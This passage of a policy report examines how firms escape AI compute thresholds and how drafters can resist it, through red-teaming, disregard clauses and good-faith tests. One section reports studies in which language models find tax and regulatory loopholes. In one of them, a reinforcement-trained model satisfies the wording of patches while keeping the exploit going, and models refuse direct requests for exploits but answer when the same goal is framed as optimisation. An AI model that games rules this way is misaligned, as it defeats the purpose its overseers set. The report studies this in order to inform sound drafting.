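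They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try hard to cheat. That figure comes from reasoning about a proposed system, not from measurements at a company that has used one. If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total compute, it could still be a large error, because a company that reported 20% for capability work could really be using 26%, nearly a third more. For counting a training run, though, a 6% error would be a large improvement on the 30% that the Commission accepts.

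Drafters can test one proposed check by calculating how often it would select a disguised project. Each report would describe some non-capability projects, perhaps 30, chosen at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to be drawn. A disguised project that used 5% of the non-capability compute would appear in a given report with a probability of 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. At 1% of the compute, the probability falls to 26% for one report but rises to 84% over six reports, or 12 weeks. However, the company writes the descriptions, so drawing the project helps only if an auditor then looks at the work itself.

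### Firms as attackers and beneficiaries

AI developers know best where a compute definition is weak, and they benefit from not disclosing the weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on counting compute illustrates the problem, because every item it excludes or doesn't mention, from discarded runs to synthetic data, lowers the total for the Forum's members.

The exclusions may still be right. The Commission and the Joint Research Centre's experts also leave out discarded runs, though they have no stake in a low count. As a rough test, a drafter can accept an industry exclusion more readily when disinterested experts reach it independently. The Commission and the experts disagree about synthetic data, so the drafter has to work through the arguments there and not take the Forum's silence as a sign that the question is minor.

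Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which are "not disinterested". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) draws on earlier work, including by Wei and colleagues, which finds that AI is especially exposed to capture because the regulated firms are often best placed to produce the technical knowledge regulators need.

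Tran and colleagues' own results are milder than this literature would suggest. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. If firms were flooding regulators with technical material, business comments should have cited the most. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that business comments supplied less evidence overall than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

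The study can't settle the question for loopholes, though, because it counts what commenters cited and can't detect what they chose to leave out. Its data can't distinguish a company that knows how to halve its compute count under a draft definition and says nothing from one that has found no such method. Companies can also exert influence in private meetings, which leave no comments to count.

Publishing all comments lets rivals and academics challenge a proposed exclusion, but it may also reveal a loophole before the drafters have fixed it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies would find it harder to ignore inconvenient comments if they had to publish a reply to every reported scheme, giving either the fix or the reason for not making one.

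Independent teams have no stake in the outcome but know less about how companies work. They have still done useful work on compute rules. In February 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos described loopholes in the existing thresholds, and Casper and colleagues proposed accounting principles meant to make gaming harder. The act California passed that September closed one of the loopholes by counting later fine-tuning, but it didn't mention distillation or synthetic data. A public body could pay for such work and give the teams confidential access to training records, which academics currently lack.

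Rewards could persuade insiders to disclose some of the loopholes they know about. In the invented example above, moving work into an uncounted category is worth $11 million to one developer under a mild law and far more under a strict one. A regulator is unlikely to offer more than that, so rewards would mostly attract people who do not share in the gain, such as former employees, consultants and rivals that can't use the scheme themselves. A sensible programme would pay only the first person to report a scheme, base the payment on the scheme's score, and protect people whose employment contracts would otherwise forbid them to speak. It would exclude the drafters, who could otherwise write a loophole and collect the reward for reporting it.

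Conflict-of-interest rules matter most at the scoring stage. Many of the best engineers own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one, and former regulators may advise firms that the rule would cover. Barring all of them would leave a weak team. It would be more practical to require team members to declare their shareholdings, clients and recent employers. Company staff could then propose schemes and explain the engineering, but would not decide which schemes the drafters repair.

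### Finding loopholes with language models

A language model is a cheaper attacker, and can read a long statute and propose hundreds of schemes in an afternoon. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested this on US tax law in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* They reconstructed 36 known schemes for reducing tax, most from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of abusive transactions. Each scheme took a tax expert at least nine hours to write out and check.

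The researchers gave two models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax expert then graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a scheme that would work in 11 of 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so in seven. A scheme counted as working even if it differed from the known one, and one of o1-preview's appears to be entirely new. That scheme used a shared investment fund to pass most of a loss to one taxpayer and most of the matching gain to others within the same tax year.

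Telling good schemes from bad ones was harder. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that it would certainly fail, then asked a newer set of models whether each altered scheme was at least arguable under the law. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, and Claude 4 accepted 20. When models graded other models' schemes, their grades agreed only loosely with the expert's. A drafter who used such models would have received some real schemes among a larger number of plausible failures, and would have needed expensive lawyers to sort them.

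*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a model finds loopholes without being asked to. The researchers took 32 real sets of rules, covering subjects such as drug patents, insider trading and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, to maximize its score in a simulation of each set. The trained model rediscovered 61% of the closed loopholes, and 91% of the strategies it found matched a real loophole.

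Training helped less than the headline figure implies. The same model without extra training found 54% of the loopholes when given an equal number of attempts. A legislature's staff could therefore get most of the benefit by asking a model without extra training for many answers. Some of the success may come from memory, because journalists and officials had written about these loopholes. But the untrained model also found 61% of the loopholes that the researchers had planted in invented worlds, which it can't have read about.

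The drug-patent case is the most encouraging for drafters. The repairs suggested by the model's exploits followed the order of the real reforms, from a change Congress made in 2003 and a restriction the Supreme Court imposed in 2013 to measures still in unpassed bills.

The experiment also tested repairs by adding a plain-language patch after each successful exploit and having the model try again. When Liu and colleagues extended this to 100 rounds for five sets of rules, new loopholes kept appearing. Many patches blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so the model learned to satisfy the patch and continue the exploit. Similarly, if a compute definition only adds the words "synthetic data", a developer can avoid it by calling the work something else. Counting any compute that a developer uses to produce its training material blocks the mechanism itself.

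Both experiments used models well behind the best available in December 2026, so the scores probably understate what a drafter could get now. Liu and colleagues did not test leading commercial models, and their simulator was a language model working from a simplified version of each rule. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge on 93 of 100 sampled matches.

Some gaps are easier to find with a program that applies fixed rules. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes an attempt to find contradictions in the US tax code. Language models failed at the main reasoning but helped turn the statute into a formal program, though people had to fix many errors. The program could then apply the rules the same way every time. A compute definition is much shorter than a tax code and mostly arithmetic, so it should be easier to formalize.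 A program could run through combinations of compute, cost and company and list every case that fell into no category. It would almost certainly have caught the missing category in SB 1047, and probably the two-firm gap in the Commission's guidelines. It would not have caught the synthetic data problem in California, because it covers only the activities that someone has written into it.

Firms can use the same tools. The LessWrong post *can we rely on law* argues that the state has the advantage if it prepares, because it can draft in private for months, use the strongest models before it publishes, and write the rules under which courts judge a scheme. If the state carries on as usual, firms have the advantage, because they adopt new tools faster and can study the public rule while their own plans stay private. Three months after the state drafts a bill with the best model of 2027, firms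 might have better ones. AI developers are in an even stronger position than other firms because they can use their own models to find loopholes and have each new model before any regulator does.

Liu and colleagues also found that models often refused when a researcher asked outright how to exploit a rule, but almost never when asked to get the best result under it. A regulator looking for loopholes will tend to ask outright, so it is likely to be refused more often than a firm that asks for the best result while planning its business.

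This makes it risky to publish a list of schemes, even old ones. Blair-Stanek and colleagues released only five of their 36 tax schemes, gave all of them to IRS researchers, and offer the rest to researchers who sign an agreement. A regulator could similarly limit what it releases from a red-team exercise, publishing each repair at once but withholding the scheme that prompted it until the repaired rule has taken effect.

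### What no study has measured

No study has yet tested whether firms avoid red-teamed rules less than other rules. The tax and simulation experiments measure how many known loopholes a model can find, not how many a drafter would close or how much avoidance would remain. Liu and colleagues list human red-team review among the defences they did not test. MIRI's cost estimate comes from a simulator, the 6% figure in the compute-accounting proposal is a forecast, and the EU changed its text without publishing a measure of how easy either version was to avoid.

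A comparison would be especially difficult for AI rules because few developers are near the threshold and most keep their compute counts secret. A legislature could still collect some evidence cheaply. It could plant a few gaps in a draft without telling the attackers and record how many they found. It could also seal the attackers' list of unrepaired schemes and open it two years later to compare it with the schemes firms had actually used. If most of those schemes were on the list, the drafters had known about the weaknesses and accepted them. If few were, the exercise had missed the schemes firms went on to use, and better wording alone would not have been enough.

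## Clauses that disregard steps taken to escape a rule

Red-teaming a draft protects it only against schemes that somebody has thought of. Tax, merger and competition laws often deal with the rest through a disregard clause, a kind of anti-circumvention clause. Under such a clause, the authority ignores a step that a firm took to escape the rule and applies the rule to what is left. The clause can apply even if the firm did not lie or hide anything, and the firm may face no penalty beyond having to comply.

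A disregard clause usually has five parts: the arrangements it covers, a test of the firm's purpose, a comparison with what the firm would otherwise have done, a burden of proof, and a consequence. A US merger case that ended in July 2026 involved all five.

### One merger case, part by part

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) administers Rule 801.90, a disregard clause under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the US merger-notification law. If firms use any transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, the antitrust agencies disregard it and look at the substance of the deal to decide whether the firms should have notified them.

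In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of heart devices, bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech of Singapore for $115 million, plus small later payments. Deals worth $119.5 million or more required notification, so the companies did not file one and closed the deal the same day. Eighteen days later Edwards paid $25 million for non-voting shares in Genesis itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) treats that investment as part of the price.

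Edwards and Genesis split one payment into two, and the evidence of their purpose was unusually plain. Genesis valued JC Medical at $125 million to $150 million and would not accept an offer below the threshold. Edwards wanted to avoid a review because it was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor. The two sides agreed on a lower price plus an investment to make up the difference, and the email with the two term sheets presented them as a single transaction. Edwards told JenaValve that the deal had escaped review because it was "below the threshold! Intentional".

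The comparison was also easy because Genesis had already valued the company. The deal reached the threshold if $4.5 million of the $25 million, or 18%, was extra payment for JC Medical.

The government had to prove both purpose and substance, but no court tested its evidence because both companies settled and denied any violation. Disregarding the division meant that the duty to notify had applied since closing. Each company therefore faced a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, or about $38 million by the date of the complaint. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, which the FTC called the largest total ever for failing to file. The penalties came from the ordinary duty to notify, and Rule 801.90 added none.

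If Edwards had really paid only $115 million, it would have done nothing wrong, even if it had picked that price to escape review. FTC staff explained in a post on an earlier case that there is no violation unless the substance of the deal is reportable. Rule 801.90 therefore applies to firms that reshape or split a deal, but not to a firm that actually stays below the threshold. On the same reading, a similar clause in an AI law would not affect a developer that trained a smaller model.

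### How strong the purpose must be

Firms usually have more than one reason for what they do, so the wording of the purpose test matters a great deal. A drafter can require that escaping the rule was the firm's sole purpose, its main purpose, or one of its main purposes.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, lost a case in 2026 because the relevant test required tax to be "the" main purpose, not just "a" main purpose. It wanted to apply the UK's disclosure rules for tax schemes to a plan that two firms, Property118 and Cotswold Barristers, had sold to landlords. The tribunal rejected the firms' central argument, but they won because it found that the landlords had two main purposes, a tax relief and avoiding the need to refinance their mortgages (Tax Policy Associates, 2026). Although the case concerned a disclosure rule, the same wording would have the same effect in a disregard clause, since a firm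 could defeat it with a second genuine reason of equal weight.

A clause that asks whether escape was one of the main purposes makes the authority's task easier, but the authority can still lose. The tax treaty between the UK and Ireland withholds an exemption from a company if one of its main purposes in acquiring a claim was to take advantage of that exemption. HMRC argued that Burlington Loan Management, which had bought such a claim, must have had that purpose because the purchase would have made no economic sense without the exemption. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, according to Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management*, and held that taking advantage of an exemption means more than benefiting from it. If drafters want a clause to apply whenever a firm would not have taken a step without the benefit of escaping the rule, they therefore have to write that test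 into the clause.

FTC staff use a different test, which looks at whether a structure's benefit came from avoiding or delaying the required filing. In March 2016, Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical business before its financial year ended, which left no time to notify the antitrust agencies and wait for their review. Toshiba sold the buyer, Canon, one non-voting share and a set of options for roughly $6 billion, and sold the voting shares to a specially created company for $900. Canon took control after the review. Toshiba's wish to avoid bankruptcy may well have been legitimate, but the staff reasoned that it got its money early only because the structure delayed the filing. The staff would not have called the structure an avoidance device if its benefit had been a tax saving unrelated to the filing.

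This test works better than a ranking of purposes when a firm has mixed motives, because the authority doesn't have to weigh one reason against another. HSF Kramer objects that the inquiry isn't that simple, since firms may lawfully choose a price or a company structure precisely because it needs no filing.

Some clauses apply regardless of purpose. Section 75A of the UK's Finance Act 2003 applies when a buyer acquires land through a series of transactions. HMRC compares the property tax on the whole series with the tax on an imaginary direct sale and charges the higher amount. *SDLT avoidance* (Roberts, 2013) reports that HMRC won the first detailed case on the provision regardless of the taxpayer's motive. Under such a clause, officials don't have to search for incriminating emails, but firms that weren't thinking about the tax are also affected. It works for land because a direct sale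 is easy to imagine and price.

### The main texts compared

| Provision | Test of purpose | What the authority applies the rule to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 801.90 | The device was for the purpose of avoiding notification | The substance of the deal | The duty applied from the start, with daily penalties |
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | The firm split its services in order to circumvent the thresholds | In effect, the undivided services | The Commission can designate the firm anyway |
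| UK general anti-abuse rule | A tax advantage was a main purpose, and the arrangement is abusive | A just and reasonable substitute | Tax due, and a penalty of up to 60% |
| UK section 75A | None | An imaginary direct sale | Tax on that sale |
| US economic substance doctrine | The taxpayer had no substantial purpose apart from tax, or its position did not really change | The transaction without its tax benefits | Tax due, and a penalty of 20% or 40% |
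| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Affiliates acted "purposely and unreasonably" to limit or avoid liability | The affiliates as one group | Joint liability |

The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, is the closest of these to a compute threshold. The act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes certain financial tests and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a firm to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around these thresholds. The European Commission can demand information when it suspects a firm has done this.

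In the best-known dispute about splitting under the act, Apple argued that Safari was three separate browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version passed the threshold. In September 2023 the Commission treated Safari as a single service under the act's rules on what counts as one service, not under Article 13, and did not need to prove anything about Apple's purpose. Drafters can similarly cover the foreseeable ways of splitting in the definition and leave the disregard clause for the others.

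Under the US economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, a transaction qualifies for its tax benefits only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose for it apart from its federal income tax effects. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction, and acting on professional advice in good faith is no defence.

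The statute applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", a word Congress did not define. In 2023 a federal court in Colorado ruled against the telecoms group Liberty Global and treated the two tests as also settling whether the doctrine was relevant. In November 2025, fifteen years after Congress put the doctrine into statute, the US Tax Court disagreed in *Patel* and held that judges must decide relevance separately.

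### AI laws

The closest thing to a disregard clause in an AI bill was in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed. A court would have ignored corporate formalities and held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had both taken steps, when setting up their corporate structure, to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability, and ended up with a structure that frustrated the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction.

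This clause would have stopped a laboratory from putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. It concerned who pays after a violation, so it would not have affected which models were covered. If two subsidiaries had each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a court could not have used the clause to add their operations together. The bill's definition of a person, which included groups acting in concert, might have allowed a court to do so.

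SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's July text have no disregard clause. Recital 22 of the EU's AI Act cites circumvention as a reason the act covers foreign providers whose systems' output people use in the EU. That coverage is fixed and doesn't depend on the provider's purpose. The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, which is simpler than applying a disregard clause because it doesn't have to establish why the developer kept the compute count low.

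### Few cases, mostly settled

American agencies have used Rule 801.90 only occasionally. In 1988 the government brought cases against several investors, including Donald Trump, who had arranged for an investment bank to buy shares in a target company on their behalf. Neither the bank nor the investor had bought enough on its own to require notification. Trump agreed to pay $750,000. In 1992 the construction company Beazer paid $760,000 after it bought $14.8 million of a target's shares, just under what was then the $15 million threshold, and acquired more through a partnership with two financial institutions. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each in 2019, and the Edwards settlement followed in 2026.

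All the defendants in these cases settled, so the agencies have not lost any of them, but courts have said very little about the rule's limits. The agencies also seem to have chosen cases in which one party was plainly acting for another or in which money had changed hands before the filing.

The rule can have an effect without a lawsuit. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk was trying to buy the drug developer Metsera by paying $6 billion for convertible stock before filing for antitrust review. The FTC wrote to Novo's lawyers, warning that firms cannot escape review by splitting an acquisition into steps and filing only at the end. Pfizer, whose own bid had already cleared review, eventually bought Metsera.

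Nvidia's $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with Groq, which two senators questioned, is a harder case. The FTC's top antitrust official said in March 2026 that such deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). But HSF Kramer argues that the past cases don't fit because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others, nobody acted as a secret agent, and the deal's structure did not change after a review.

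FTC staff have long held that a nonexclusive licence is not an asset under the merger rules, and hiring people doesn't require a filing. So if the agencies disregarded the deal's form and found that its substance was a licence and some new employees, the deal would still not be reportable. To require a filing, they would have to show that Nvidia had in effect bought the company. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that the agency can't write a "one-size-fits-all rule" for these deals, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), though the agency is looking at individual ones. It has promised to propose new merger-notification rules by the end of 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Substance Over Form* (2026).

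A clause like Rule 801.90 lets a regulator recombine what a firm has split up, but not add a category that the definition leaves out. If a compute definition plainly excluded synthetic data, a regulator who applied it to the "substance" of a training project would still have to exclude that data. To have it counted, the drafter would have to let the regulator depart from the definition as well, which is a much larger power.

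### The UK's double test and its panel

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, which took effect in July 2013, lets the tax authority, HMRC, cancel a tax advantage even if the taxpayer followed every word of the tax code. Parliament attached safeguards to this power.

HMRC has to show that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. Almost any tax planning would meet that test, so HMRC must also show that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who personally finds the scheme unreasonable must still rule for the taxpayer if others could reasonably disagree. Contrived or abnormal steps count against the taxpayer, as does exploiting a shortcoming in the legislation.

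Before HMRC can use the rule, it must normally refer the arrangement to an advisory panel of outside experts. Three members consider each case, normally within 60 days of receiving the material, according to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*. Courts must take the panel's opinion into account but can reject it. The panel also approves HMRC's guidance on the rule, which includes examples of ordinary tax planning that the rule does not cover.

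When the rule took effect, Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) objected that the tax professionals on the advisory panel would decide what counted as reasonable in their own trade. It predicted that HMRC would hardly dare to proceed if even one member sided with the taxpayer, which would in effect give each member a veto. But all twelve opinions the panel had published by May 2018 were in HMRC's favour, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *General Anti-abuse Rule Advisory Panel* (2018).

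That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer. At least 80% of the 19 opinions published by June 2022 concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022). We would expect the same pattern if HMRC feared a veto and sent only its safest cases. The panel has since shown that it can disagree with HMRC. Taxation's *Has the GAAR panel reached the limit of its powers* describes a scheme involving company loans that the panel considered a reasonable course of action, even though it thought the scheme went against the law's policy and exploited a shortcoming.

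By 2021, HMRC had issued over 3,700 notices applying a small number of opinions to taxpayers, mostly buyers of mass-marketed schemes. Reusing opinions saves a lot of work when thousands of people buy the same scheme, but it would save much less in an industry with a handful of developers, each with its own project.

The courts have added little. The first tribunal case in which HMRC relied on a panel opinion came in 2023, ten years after the rule began, according to Tax Journal. Wired Orthodontics, a dental supplies company, had bought £300,000 of gold for its two directors. The emails confirming the gold's purchase and sale were sent one minute apart, according to the tribunal's decision, published by the National Archives. The directors drew the value out of the company as cash. The dealer took no real risk but charged £40,500. The tribunal held that the payments were taxable under ordinary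 law, so it did not need the anti-abuse rule. Taxation's *Taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal* (2024) reports that the Upper Tribunal found no arguable grounds for an appeal in August 2024.

The directors entered into the scheme in October 2014, more than a year after the rule took effect, so the rule did not deter them. At the time, the worst result they faced was paying the tax they would have owed anyway. The 60% penalty applies only to arrangements from September 2016 onward. Tax Journal suggests that the penalty is one reason so few taxpayers go to a tribunal. But fewer appeals do not necessarily mean fewer schemes, and the numbers of opinions and notices do not measure how much avoidance the rule has prevented.

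HMRC's record with narrower clauses is mixed for more mundane reasons. The UK's rules on transactions in securities let it tax some payments to shareholders as income. Ross Martin's *HMRC lose anti-avoidance case due to assessments being out of time* reports that in 2026 a tribunal agreed these rules applied to Ian Oscroft and three other taxpayers, but HMRC lost because it had issued its assessments too late. Solicitor News' *Upper Tribunal rejects appeal over company capital reduction* reports that in September HMRC won an appeal about a company that had repaid capital in 2015. A decision eleven years after the event may be tolerable for a tax bill, but a regulator that wanted safety tests before a model's release would need an answer in weeks.

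### Whether the clause makes a precise rule vague again

A purpose test takes away some of the certainty that a number gives firms. HSF Kramer concedes that the line between lawful structuring and avoidance under Rule 801.90 is "necessarily imprecise" and warns against penalizing firms on the lawful side. This is a real drawback, but mainly for firms that know they have rearranged something near the threshold. Firms that are far from the threshold or have taken no unusual steps can still rely on the number.

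Drafters have tried to reduce the uncertainty in several ways, such as the UK's double reasonableness test, which gives the taxpayer the benefit of any serious doubt. The rule therefore catches only extreme cases, which is why so many of the panel's opinions are alike. Tax Adviser complains that practitioners learn little from them about less obvious arrangements.

Published examples cost less than a panel. Rule 801.90, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, includes its own examples. In the first, two companies form a joint venture through a new subsidiary instead of filing. Good examples fall on both sides of the line and include the hard cases, because an honest firm learns nothing new from a list made up only of outrageous schemes.

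Examples can also become loopholes. In 2003 FTC staff advised that a special dividend, which a company can pay out before a sale to lower its price, could never be an avoidance device. This gave firms a safe way to bring a deal under the threshold. In September 2020 the staff withdrew the advice so that they could examine such dividends case by case (FTC 2020). A better-drafted safe harbour, meaning conduct that the law declares acceptable in advance, would state its conditions and expiry date.

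An advance ruling gives a firm the most certainty, because the authority answers a question about that firm's own plan. Firms can ask FTC staff for informal advice on merger filings. A letter on the FTC website about a medical network's planned consolidation explains why the purchases would fall outside the size test, then discusses Rule 801.90 and the purpose of the plan. The UK's rules on transactions in securities give taxpayers a right to apply for clearance, and HMRC must normally respond within 30 days.

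A ruling relies on the facts that the firm supplies, so it should lapse if the firm leaves something out or changes the plan. The authority also needs staff who understand the subject well enough to answer quickly. A firm may hesitate to disclose a commercially sensitive plan, especially if an unfavorable ruling would mark it out for investigation.

Drafters can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess by separating the decision to disregard a firm's steps from the penalty. In the Edwards case, a structure that failed in 2026 produced daily penalties running back to 2024. A milder clause could impose the ordinary duties from the day the authority rules, and reserve backdated penalties for firms that misdescribed their plans or never asked for a ruling. A firm that was honestly unsure would then lose little by asking, and would be choosing a larger risk if it stayed silent.

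## Good-faith and intent requirements

A disregard clause takes away what a firm gained by escaping a rule. Some laws go further and make the firm's honesty or purpose a condition of legal protection or an element of an offence. How well these clauses have worked depends largely on what the drafters meant by good faith and on who had to prove it.

### Three meanings of good faith

The Californian developer in the earlier example treats itself as outside SB 53 because it shifted part of its planned training compute to generating synthetic data. Whether it acted in good faith depends on which of three meanings a court uses.

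If good faith means honest belief, a developer passes if it sincerely believed that the data did not count, however careless it was. If it means reasonable conduct, the developer must have acted as a careful one would, which includes reading the act and taking advice. If it means loyalty to a rule's purpose, the developer fails if it tried to defeat what the legislature wanted, even if its reading of the act is correct.

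| What the developer does | Honest belief | Reasonable conduct | Loyalty to the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the work to escape the act, after careful advice that the data does not count | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Generates the data for its quality and assumes, without checking, that it does not count | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Privately concludes that the data counts, but denies it using an argument that many lawyers would accept | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |

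The first row describes the case that worries lawmakers most, and only a duty of loyalty covers it. If a statute requires "good faith" without defining it, a court will have to choose a definition, and the developer will argue for honest belief.

### Share-trading plans

US law forbids company insiders to trade shares while aware of important information that the public does not have. Because executives often have such information, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000. The rule lets executives set up a trading plan while unaware of such information and go ahead with the planned sales even if they learn some later. The plan is a defence against a charge of insider trading, and the executive has to prove that it meets the rule's conditions. From the beginning, one condition was that the executive entered into the plan in good faith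 and not as part of a scheme to evade the insider-trading ban.

That condition did not prevent abuse. Alan Jagolinzer's 2009 study, *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that insiders who used plans earned larger abnormal returns (gains beyond what general market movements explain) than colleagues who did not. *Gaming the System*, by Larcker, Quinn and Tayan, examined sales made under 20,595 plans between 2016 and 2020. When the first sale came within 30 days of the plan's adoption, the share price fell by 2.5% relative to the company's industry over the next six months. The fall was 1.5% after a wait of 30 to 60 days, and it disappeared after 60 days. About half of the plans covered a single sale, which makes them little different from an ordinary order to sell, and share prices fell after these sales however long the wait.

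The evidence was mixed. A study described in McCombs School of Business' *SEC Insider Trading Rule Has Loopholes* found that chief executives profited less from stock sales made under trading plans than from other sales, except when they sold a large part of their holdings.

Few outsiders could check whether executives had made their plans honestly. Executives did not have to publish the plans. The forms they sent to the SEC recorded adoption dates, but from 2016 to 2019 they sent 99% of these forms by post. According to Larcker and colleagues, the agency kept the paper forms in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days.

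The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) repaired the rule in two ways. It added fixed limits:

- Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first sale.
- Insiders generally may not run overlapping plans, and may use only one single-sale plan in any 12 months.
- Directors and officers must certify in the plan that they know nothing important that is not public and are acting in good faith.
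- Companies must disclose when directors and officers adopt or end plans.

The SEC also extended the good-faith condition to the whole life of the trading plan, so an insider must now have "acted in good faith with respect to" it. The SEC was worried about executives who left their plans unchanged but timed company announcements to suit the scheduled sales. It rejected a commenter's proposal to require only that insiders modify plans in good faith, because that wording might miss such executives.

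Many companies and law firms objected that the extended condition was vague. The SEC replied that the term had applied to insiders for two decades, and gave the example of an executive who acts in bad faith by getting the company to release news at a time that makes the planned sales more profitable. It also agreed that a cancellation imposed by the company, outside the insider's control or influence, may not by itself call the insider's good faith into question. For single-sale plans, it refused to define a single transaction more closely because a sharper line "could create incentives to design" plans around it.

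Published studies disagree about the effects of the 2022 amendment to Rule 10b5-1. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, found that the share of plan sales made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Plan sales also became less likely to precede price falls or disappointing earnings. Insiders who had previously sold soon after adopting plans cut their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than other insiders. The early sellers continued to trade opportunistically outside plans, but the researchers found no general shift of abuse from plans to other trades.

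Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates when the executives adopted their plans. They agree that the reform closed the loopholes but found that executives' abnormal returns did not decline. They suggest that some executives had policed themselves before the reform and that others afterwards moved their opportunistic trades to the edge of the new limits.

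Neither result isolates the effect of the good-faith condition, because the SEC introduced it together with the 90-day wait, which by itself would explain the drop from 31.1% to 1.7%. *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) also reports that from 2020 onward, law firms were urging companies to tighten their own trading policies, which are often stricter than the law. Part of the improvement may therefore come from company lawyers who turned a broad legal standard into fixed internal rules.

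One form of abuse has survived, partly because of how the clause is designed. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after insiders ended their plans, which suggests that some cancelled sales when they expected good news. An executive who cancels a sale and keeps the shares has made no trade, and so needs no defence. Failing the good-faith condition only removes a defence, so the condition has little effect on that executive.

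A condition that applied only at the start would cover what the AI developer believed when it fixed its training plan, while an extended condition would also cover a decision halfway through training to relabel weeks of reinforcement learning as data work.

### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. In 1986 Congress made it an offence to split, or structure, a transaction for the purpose of evading the report. The criminal penalties applied to anyone "willfully violating" the ban.

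In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a Nevada casino with $100,000 in cash to pay part of a gambling debt. Casino staff told him that they would have to report the cash payment but could accept a cashier's cheque without reporting it. They provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He learned that the banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from different banks.

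In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn a conviction for structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid bank reports. Ratzlaf plainly meant to avoid the reports, but the Court ruled for him because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was itself illegal. The majority thought people might split deposits for reasons that were not wicked, such as fear that a bank's report would attract burglars or a wish to hide money from a former spouse.

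The decision gave a defence to anyone who could plausibly claim ignorance of the ban, and Congress removed the word "willfully" from the structuring offence within months. Prosecutors still have to prove that the person split the money to evade the report, but not that the person knew this was a crime. In the AI example, the Supreme Court's reading would protect a developer that moved its operations to escape the threshold but believed this was lawful. Under the amended test, the developer's purpose of escaping the threshold would be enough for liability.

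The fix made the offence easier to prove but also caught people who had done nothing else wrong. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small cash-only restaurant in Iowa and had kept her deposits below $10,000. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government later dropped the case. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of such seizures and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine cases out of ten. By then the IRS had announced that it would focus on money from illegal sources, and in 2019 Congress wrote a similar limit on its seizures into law.

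The trouble arose because the law tested only whether someone meant to evade the report, so evasion was an offence even when there was no crime for the report to reveal. A drafter can avoid this by also requiring that the evasion defeat something the rule is meant to protect, as Congress in effect did for seizures.

### Emissions defeat devices

Car makers must pass an emissions test before they can sell a model. A defeat device is a feature that makes the emission controls work less well on the road than in the test. American regulations define it mainly by its effect, as a feature that makes the controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions, including one for protecting the engine from damage.

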